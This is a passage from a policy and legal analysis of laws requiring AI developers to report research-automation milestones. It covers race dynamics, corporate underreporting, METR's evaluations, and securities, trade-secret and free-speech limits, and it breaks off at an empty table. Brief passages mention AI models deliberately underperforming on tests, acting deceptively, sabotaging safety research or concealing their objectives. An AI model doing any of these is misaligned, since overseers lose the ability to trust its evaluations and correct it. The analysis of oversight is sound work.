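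Delaying an announcement gives the leader time, but it helps less if competitors are close. Suppose a rival would need six months to reach a milestone alone, and news of someone else's success would shorten its remaining work by a third. With an immediate notice, the rival would finish in four months. With a notice after three months, it would have three months of work left and finish that in two, for a total of five. The delay halves the time the rival saves, but it keeps the public uninformed for three months. A rival only two months behind would reach the milestone before the delayed notice appeared. An immediate notice would have saved that rival about three weeks, so the delay would preserve only that much of the lead.

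Reports that go only to the government reduce all three effects the most. In Ding's example, the competitor never sees the confidential report. Real reports might leak, though, and an inaccurate leak can provoke a race as easily as an accurate one. In the Navier–Stokes case, a short, accurate statement that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the related problem might have caused less of a rush than the rumour did. Officials could reduce the danger of inaccurate leaks by preparing a public notice in advance and publishing it immediately if a report leaked.

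Leaving out the method is the remedy that sacrifices the least, since the public rarely needs technical details to judge whether a milestone matters. In a two-part system, the short first notice would be safe to publish, but the fuller second report would be riskier, because a company that explained the likely causes of a sudden improvement would be telling its competitors what to investigate. That explanation should go to the regulator, and the public version could describe the tests and safeguards in general terms.

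A public notice still creates pressure, but a law could offset some of it by requiring companies to report slowdowns as well as progress. If a company paused its automated research after reaching a milestone, its competitors should hear about the pause as quickly as they hear about the milestone, because in the model that Fudenberg and Koh describe, late news of a stop can keep both firms racing.

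## Whether developers would report truthfully

A company that expects rivals to read its notices has a reason not to send them. The company also runs the tests, keeps the records and decides whether a result meets the legal definition, so it can leave a milestone unreported without stating anything false.

### Four kinds of underreporting

Concealment is the plainest kind of untruthful reporting, in which a company leaves out or misstates a result it must report. To prove concealment, an investigator needs the test result, the filing and some evidence that the people who approved the filing knew about the result.

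A company can also avoid a reportable result by not running the test. This is illegal only if the law sets a deadline for testing. If the law requires a test within two weeks of a model's first internal use, for example, a missing record is enough to prove a violation.

Weak testing is harder to punish. Scores depend on the set-up, so a developer might get 35% after two days' work on it and 60% after a month's. An examiner with a saved copy of the model could repeat the test and show that the first score was too low, but honest testers make the same mistake. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. A model might also score low deliberately, which would deceive its developer too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude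 that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done this.

In the fourth kind, the company reads the trigger narrowly. Everyone may agree on the facts but disagree about whether they meet the definition. A company could also pick a defensible method that gives a number below the trigger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. If companies had to report at 2, the choice of analysis could decide whether a report was due.

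| Kind of underreporting | Can a regulator prove it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes, if the records survive |
| No test | Yes, if the law set a date for the test |
| Weak test | The error, if a copy of the model survives; the intent, rarely |
| Narrow reading | Only if the wording clearly rules out the company's reading |

### What silence is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover an unreported milestone, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the company gains by staying silent. A company that cared only about money would report when

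*p* × *F* > *G*.

New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a developer would gain by concealing a milestone, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of scale. If a developer earns $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month, and an extra month's lead over its rivals raises one month's revenue by 5%, the lead is worth $50 million.

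The maximum fine is 2% of that. Even if discovery were certain, the fine would exceed the gain from staying silent only if silence protected less than about 14 hours of the lead. With a 10% chance of discovery, that threshold falls to under an hour and a half.

A report might shorten the company's lead by much less than a month, since a notice that leaves out the method gives rivals little direction. If it cut the lead by three days, *G* would be $5 million, still five times the maximum fine.

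| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if silence is worth $50 million | Penalty needed if it is worth $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | $50 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $10 million |
| 100% | $50 million | $5 million |

A company caught concealing a milestone could be fined and also lose customers and staff, and many executives obey the law without calculating whether breaking it would benefit them. The inequality is therefore a poor guide to how a typical developer would behave. It is more useful for predicting what the least scrupulous developer would do, and that developer's silence would matter most.

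A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $360 million for this company, so hiding a result to gain $50 million would be unprofitable once the chance of discovery passed 14%. But a heavy penalty for hiding results also gives companies more reason to avoid testing, so the penalty for skipping a required test would have to be about as large.

With personal liability, executives would weigh their own punishment against a gain that goes mostly to the company. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, and those who wilfully certify false ones can face up to 20 years in prison. ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, though its blueprint does not mention prison. Certification deters concealment more than it deters weak testing, since an executive who never asked how thoroughly the staff had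 tested a model could still sign honestly. A better certificate would also state which tests the company ran and how much work went into them.

Companies that file a wrong report need protection if they correct it in good faith. Suppose a company discovers in May that its March filing understated a model's ability. If a correction brought the full penalty *F*, correcting would cost *F*, while silence would have an expected cost of only *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of being caught. A purely financial calculation would therefore always favour silence. ARI's protection for companies that find and fix their own errors removes that incentive. It would need a cut-off, such as the day an examiner first asks about the filing. Otherwise a company could deliberately understate a model's ability and correct the figure only when somebody noticed.

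### OpenAI and the Midas Project

An early dispute under California's SB 53 depended on a narrow point of interpretation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

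OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the intent in the report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies.

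The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no finding for or against OpenAI appears to have become public since. The office's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the summer's security incidents.

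OpenAI may always have intended its reading of the framework, but the timing weakens its position because it published the clarification together with the model that needed it. The Midas Project could make its case only because the framework, the model and the safety report were all public. If the model had stayed inside the company, OpenAI could have adopted the same reading and no watchdog would have known there was anything to dispute.

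### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's assessments of research automation led to a longer disagreement, mostly about evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

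By summer, the question was whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the policy in force since July, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the confidential version. In that version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

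On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, also thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the prospectus, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model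 and the prospectus covers the company's direction.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%, because he attributes more of it to extra computing power. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate by METR's estimate and to less than 1.5 times by Tadepalli's.

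Anthropic gave METR the less flattering version and announced the result itself, so none of this amounts to concealment. But the public report in August contained a firmer denial than the company's own analysis supported. A rule requiring notice once a company could no longer rule out having reached a threshold would have applied to the confidential version, more than two months before the prospectus, but a regulator would have needed to read that version to enforce the rule.

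### METR's exercises with developers

METR has done more than any other outside group to check such claims, and the terms have changed from one exercise to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning, and non-public information | Remove its own non-public information, or withdraw silently |
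| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, for ten business days | Review and edit the summary |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

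METR says that its pilot with the four companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relations with developers, which affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The companies do supply access and free use of their models.

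Anthropic had more power to redact the October review than the acceleration assessment, but it used that power less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing from the October review, although it could have vetoed the whole document. In the acceleration assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

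That may well be a good reason, but readers must take METR's word for a conclusion they cannot check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Still, METR published a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public wording, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access even on imperfect terms.

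These exercises also did not check compliance. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks to look for signs of accelerated research and said it was not trying to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. A statement reproduced in *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the number of claims and requests they face.

### Other ways to catch a missing report

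| Means | What it catches | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access | Weak tests and overconfident conclusions | Whatever the company withholds | Yes, by invitation |
| Resident examiners | Tests that never took place, and changes between filings | Decisions made out of their sight | No |
| Retained test records | Concealed or altered results | Abilities nobody tested | Partly |
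| Computing-power accounts | Large amounts of unreported autonomous work | A better model running on the same chips | Inside companies only |
| Comparison with the model released later | Earlier scores that were implausibly low | Models the company never releases | Yes, informally |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Facts that few employees know | Yes, with uneven protection |

Resident examiners would add the most to what exists now. ARI explains that testing a model and inspecting a company uncover different failures. A test can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test. Examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see things its way, so ARI would rotate them and limit when they can take jobs at companies they examined.

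The nearest thing in law is the annual independent audit that Illinois will require of large developers from 2028. ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough, and the audit's value will depend on which of these the auditor does. A company that had set its threshold too high could pass the first check every year.

Auditors who depend on a developer for their income may also judge it too leniently. In ARI's design, developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would pay the auditors from it. The regulator would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from any one company and inspect the auditors' work, as a public board already does for firms that audit US companies' accounts.

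All of these inspectors need records. ARI would penalise a developer for failing to keep them, even if nobody could prove that a report was false. This is sensible, since a developer might otherwise be better off destroying a test result than hiding it. SB 53 has a much narrower rule, which requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, whose bills the developers do not control. An examiner can check a developer's accounts against the total on those bills, but the bills do not show whether a chip was running an AI system that does research or serving a customer.

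A regulator can easily compare a company's report with a model it releases later. If a company reports in March that its best model completes 40% of a set of research tasks, and in April releases one that completes 80%, the regulator can ask whether the March report understated what the company had. There may be an honest explanation, because models can improve quickly, and only testing a saved copy of the March model would settle the matter. The public record also lags behind companies' internal progress. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's internal models to the public ones raised an estimate of its speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. One simple remedy would be to make companies record when most employees gained access to each model. METR used that date to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

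The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about the milestone. If each of 200 informed employees had an independent 1% chance of speaking up, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 informed employees, it would be 18%. A company that had automated much of its research might need fewer people to know, so this safeguard could weaken as the milestone approached.

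Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who notices that AI has taken over a team's research. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's law. Anthropic (2026) has a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework and preventing retaliation, but the framework is voluntary in most places and the company can rewrite the policy.

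Discovery can be likely even if no single method is reliable. If whistleblowers offered an 18% chance of discovery, an audit 40% and a later release 20%, and the three were independent, the combined chance would be 61%. The penalty needed to outweigh a $50 million gain would then be about $82 million, compared with $500 million at a 10% chance of discovery. An $82 million fine is plausible for a large company, but it is still far above New York's maximum.

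### A lesson from diesel cars

Carmakers in the United States test their own vehicles for pollution and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which retests some of them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed for years. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements showing that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA accused the company of cheating in September 2015, about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale.

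Volkswagen faced fines of up to $37,500 per car under federal law, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. It eventually paid more than $30 billion worldwide in fines, compensation and other costs, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States. The threat of such large fines did not prevent the fraud, probably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught.

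For AI, the Volkswagen case suggests that legislators should spend at least as much effort on raising the chance of detection (*p*) as on raising the penalty (*F*). The researchers who caught Volkswagen could obtain and drive its cars without the company's permission. Nobody outside a developer can get access to an internal model this way, so a milestone law would have to give examiners the right to test the model themselves.

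## Limits set by securities, trade secret and free speech law

A statute requiring companies to announce AI milestones involves three areas of US law, because an announcement gives investors news, may reveal secrets to rivals, and is compelled speech if the law requires it. Securities law already requires companies to disclose some milestones, mainly when they sell shares or when their earlier statements have become misleading. Trade secret law may entitle a company to payment for what it reveals, but it seldom lets the company refuse to report. Free speech law is the greatest threat to a public notice requirement, because a court could block the requirement altogether.

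### When a listed company may stay silent

Publicly traded companies do not have to disclose every important fact as soon as they learn it. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court held that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), it held unanimously that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, to sue over a pure omission. They can still sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

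A company must disclose information when an SEC form requires it, and must disclose important news before it sells or buys back its own shares. No item on Form 8-K covers AI capabilities, so crossing a research threshold does not by itself require the company to file the form within four business days.

Half-truths are the bigger danger for AI developers because developers say so much about their models. A shareholder lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows the risk. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. It fixed the flaw but did not tell the public. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet stated that its risks had not materially changed and referred investors to older warnings about what such problems could do. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal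 appeals court for California and other western states, allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed because Alphabet had described a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

The same reasoning could apply to a developer that warns investors that AI "may" one day do most of its research. Once AI is doing most of that research, repeating the warning unchanged could mislead investors.

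### Whether a milestone is material

These duties cover only material facts. When the effect of an event is uncertain, Basic v. Levinson requires courts to weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company as a whole. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI risk researchers reason in much the same way.

If a milestone has a 20% chance of raising a developer's value by 10%, the expected gain is 2% of that value. For Anthropic, which was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), that is $30 billion. If the same laboratory belonged to a group worth $4.5 trillion, the $30 billion would be less than 0.7% of the group's value. Courts set no fixed percentage, but a milestone at Google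 DeepMind has to matter to the whole of Alphabet, including its search and advertising businesses, before Alphabet's investors are entitled to hear about it. Anthropic has no such businesses, so a similar milestone would have a proportionally larger effect on its value.

Anthropic's own filings would also make it hard to call such a milestone immaterial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of its business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If so, Anthropic would struggle to argue that a reasonable investor would not care about major progress toward that goal.

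Materiality depends on what matters to investors, whose concerns may differ from the public's. If a new model doubles the pace of research but also makes an accident more likely, investors may consider it mostly good news. A safety problem that would harm outsiders without hurting the share price might not be material.

### Anthropic's share sale

The rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public for the first time. It has to register the sale with the SEC on Form S-1, which includes a prospectus for investors. The prospectus must describe the main risks and any known trends likely to affect the business. If it leaves out a material fact that the rules require, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

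Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to risks. The company told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models, and that its ability to measure alignment might decline as models get better at concealing their objectives.

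Anthropic made this filing public on 26 October. In the November amendment, it announced that it had met its research threshold. METR had already reached a similar conclusion, so Anthropic may have had reasons other than securities law to disclose this. Still, omitting it would have been risky for a company about to raise $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Securities law therefore probably helped prompt Anthropic to disclose one research-automation milestone, although no AI statute required it to.

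That pressure depends on the company needing money from public investors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the share sale at $131 billion. Together with the proceeds of the sale, that cash would cover about a quarter of the commitments. Revenue will pay for some of the rest. If Anthropic sells more shares to help cover the remainder, it will again have to disclose any material milestone first. A developer with enough cash could wait much longer before disclosing one.

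The offering rules can also discourage announcements. Before a company publicly files for a share sale, it generally may not offer the shares to the public, and the SEC treats publicity that builds interest in them as an offer. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, it used Rule 135, which allows a brief notice with only basic facts about the sale. Another SEC rule protects factual information that a company regularly releases to people such as customers. A system card in the usual format would probably qualify, but a one-off announcement that AI had taken over the company's research might not.

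The rules did not stop Anthropic from disclosing information about its AI. During the 171 days between its June notice and the first day of trading, it published figures on how much of its research Claude was leading, released new models and issued system cards for them. A milestone law could remove any remaining doubt by stating that the notices it requires do not count as offers of shares.

### Telling some investors first

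Regulation FD, in force since 2000, stops listed companies from giving important news to favoured investors before everyone else. If a company deliberately tells a fund manager or stock analyst something material, it must publish the news at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish promptly, which usually means within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure. A shareholder who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential can receive it privately, but generally may not trade on it.

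The rule does not cover reports to government agencies, so a listed developer can tell CAISI about a milestone without telling the market. It can also brief an outside evaluator such as METR under a confidentiality agreement. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress and federal employees from trading on such news if they learn it through their work.

Regulation FD did not apply to Anthropic before it was listed. SEC rules also let companies considering a share sale gauge large institutions' interest before filing publicly. A developer preparing to go public could therefore lawfully tell big investors about a milestone weeks before anyone else, as long as it said nothing that conflicted with its registration documents. The company would still have to disclose a material milestone in the prospectus, but those investors would have had longer to consider it.

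A company's disclosure duties under securities law depend heavily on whether it is private or listed. As Strauss and colleagues explain, private companies do not have to file regular reports, though the anti-fraud rules still apply to them. OpenAI, which is private, may not lie to its investors about a milestone, but it can tell them privately without telling the public. Microsoft, a listed company that owns part of OpenAI, might have to disclose an OpenAI milestone that was important enough to affect its own business.

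Fewer AI developers are now privately held. xAI belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and SpaceX went public in June. Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years.

### The proposal for an AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council want Form 8-K to include a new item for AI failures or changes that meaningfully affect a business. They also want the SEC to explain which AI events it considers material, and to add a section to annual reports on how companies use and oversee AI.

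One study collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model assessed the tone of those with enough text and classed about two-thirds as positive. Most filings covered contracts and other commercial news, and few mentioned safety. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet made only 56 of the filings. Companies evidently use the form more to promote their AI business than to warn about it, much as they have used voluntary announcements of capabilities.

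Strauss and colleagues base their trigger on effects rather than on what they call "an abstract AI capability". Investors, courts and company boards already know how to judge whether something has hurt a business, and no one would have to update a benchmark every few months. The trigger would also cover thousands of companies that use AI without developing it.

For research automation, however, it would often require disclosure late or not at all. Their examples include outages and errors that require compensating customers, but a model that does research better than expected has not failed. Automating most of a developer's research arguably has a meaningful effect on its operations, but a company that preferred not to disclose this could answer that no incident had occurred. The annual section might reveal more, since a developer would have to describe how it uses AI, but investors might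 have to wait a year to read it.

The proposal would also have to cover private companies. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to start filing public reports. The JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet a wealth or income test, and stopped counting employees who had received shares as pay. A vehicle that pools many people's investments can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such vehicles and cap private fundraising, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Anthropic was private when they wrote but has since listed without any change in the law, so the main effect of these measures on frontier developers would now be to require public reports from OpenAI.

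### Can a capability be a trade secret?

Federal law protects business or technical information as a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The definition is not limited to methods. The bare fact that a model can do most of a company's research could qualify, because rivals would change their plans if they knew.

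A trade secret claim would be weak in most cases. A company that has announced an automated research intern can no longer treat the intern's existence as a secret, though it could still protect unpublished test results. Protection would also be short-lived if the company planned to advertise the capability at launch. A milestone notice that omits training methods would not reveal the most valuable secrets.

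To claim that a milestone notice would reveal trade secrets, a company would have to explain what rivals could learn from it. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI has sued over it, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (*xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI argues on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. A developer objecting to a milestone notice would have to argue that a single percentage could help rivals in a similar way.

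### When the government must pay for a lost secret

Congress can require a company to disclose a milestone even if it is a trade secret. The government may then owe the company compensation under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which applies when the government takes private property for public use.

The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether publication was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978 companies knew from the law that the agency might publish, so they had no reasonable expectation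 of secrecy for data they submitted in return for permission to sell a pesticide. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek payment but could not stop the publication.

If a statute announces in advance that companies must report milestones and that the government will publish them, developers will find it hard to claim that they expected secrecy. They would have a stronger claim if Congress promised to keep the filings confidential and later voted to publish the old ones, because Monsanto's claim was strongest on those facts.

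A developer could reply that it receives nothing in exchange, because Monsanto wanted permission to sell a pesticide, while a company using its own model internally has asked for no permission. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of produce as a special benefit like a pesticide permit. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public, brand by brand. Those lists came close to being recipes, unlike a one-line milestone notice. But the cases suggest that a reporting duty would be legally safer as a condition of a licence, such as the one Representative Khanna proposes for training, than as a standalone rule.

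Any compensation owed may be small. If a notice shortened a company's lead by three days, worth $5 million in the earlier example, compensating five companies once each would cost $25 million. Detailed filings on training methods would be worth far more to rivals, so the compensation for publishing them would be higher.

### Keeping a filing confidential

Once a company has sent a milestone report to a federal agency, a journalist can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), which concerned a newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information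 is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

A company's figure for the share of its research that AI does would probably meet this standard if the company had never published it, but the exemption would not protect a figure the company had already shared in a blog post. Under a 2016 amendment, the agency must also reasonably expect harm from release before it withholds a document, so it should not do so merely because the company prefers secrecy.

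The exemption allows, but does not by itself require, an agency to keep a report secret. But the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal officials to reveal companies' trade secrets and certain other business information unless the law authorises disclosure. Congress would therefore need to state plainly which parts of a report an agency may publish, and when. Otherwise, an official who published a milestone after 90 days could risk prosecution.

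A reporting duty would also help employees who want to reveal a hidden milestone. Since 2016, federal law has protected people from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Today an employee who reveals that AI has automated a company's research may have no violation to report. If the law required companies to report that milestone, failing to do so would be a violation, and the protection would apply.

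### Three tests for required statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies share much of that protection. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts may apply to a disclosure law.

| Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | The statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |
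| Central Hudson | The law directly advances a substantial interest and requires no more than necessary | Uncertain |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law falls |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. Courts have since applied the test to cigarette warnings, meat origin labels and disclosures required by the SEC. Some judges would now limit it to misleading advertisements.

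The two more lenient tests apply to commercial speech, which centres on buying and selling. A California law required social media companies to report to the state how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit decided that these reports were not commercial speech. The court suggested that California could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but this law also made them take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirements.

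The same court blocked another California law, which required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. Companies would have given the assessments to the attorney general on request, and the law kept them from the public. Even confidential reports can therefore face free speech objections, especially if companies have to give opinions about harm. SB 53's confidential summaries may be open to the same objection, because developers assess catastrophic risk in them.

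### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI's suit against AB 2013, California's training-data law, is the case most likely to affect AI disclosure laws in the near future. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to disclose information on 12 subjects, including the sources and size of their datasets. The suit is separate from X Corp. v. Bonta, although Musk was behind both companies and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the defendant in both.

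On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In the ruling, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models on the market. He was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial, but chose the stricter Central Hudson test because the law was not aimed at misleading advertisements. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win.

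The judge also rejected xAI's complaint that the law was too vague. The phrase "high-level summary" was not especially clear, but the list of subjects after it made the duty clear enough. A milestone law that required a report on any "major capability" without further explanation would lack that protection against a vagueness challenge.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional question open.

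### Why an unreleased model is a harder case

California calls the training-data summaries its law requires "classic commercial speech," as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). That argument works because people can use the models the summaries describe. Nobody outside the company can buy or use an internal model, so a notice about one does not help a customer choose.

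The best arguments for telling the public may make a court more likely to treat the notice as political speech and apply strict scrutiny, because they present disclosure as a way to help citizens govern themselves. Kokotajlo and Ball want citizens to know about milestones so that they can debate who should hold power. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes its brief in support of the training-data law, likewise argues that transparency helps people decide as "both consumers and citizens".

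A legislature could still defend the notice under strict scrutiny. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, and a one-page notice is a small burden. Opponents would argue that a confidential report to CAISI would serve the same purpose with less compelled speech. To answer them, the government would have to show that officials cannot deal with automated research on their own, which is harder to prove than the need to warn people about a poisonous product.

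Lawmakers could also require listed companies to disclose research milestones to investors, since a milestone may affect the value of a company's shares. A notice designed to inform share buyers would have a much closer connection to commerce. The requirement would not cover a private company that sold no shares to the public, and it would cover only information that matters to investors.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect those facts to products where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. For milestone notices, their advice suggests this order, from safest to most exposed.

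| What the company must publish | Why a court might accept or reject it |
|---|---|
| "Agents completed 46% of these research tasks unaided" | It is a measurement |
| "The model crossed a threshold in our safety framework" | It reports the company's existing policy, though applying the policy takes judgement |
| "We cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" | It is a judgement about uncertain evidence |
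| "The model poses a catastrophic risk" | It is an opinion on a question that experts dispute |

The third statement is the earliest useful trigger but is harder to defend as a public notice. A law could use it to trigger a confidential report and require the company to publish only the measurement.

### One Monday in February

Suppose a large Californian developer went public in late 2026 and told investors that AI "may eventually" do most of its research. On Monday, 8 February 2027, a test shows that its newest internal model has crossed the research-automation threshold in its safety framework. Under laws now in force or due to take effect by then, the company's position is roughly as follows.

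| Audience | Must | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
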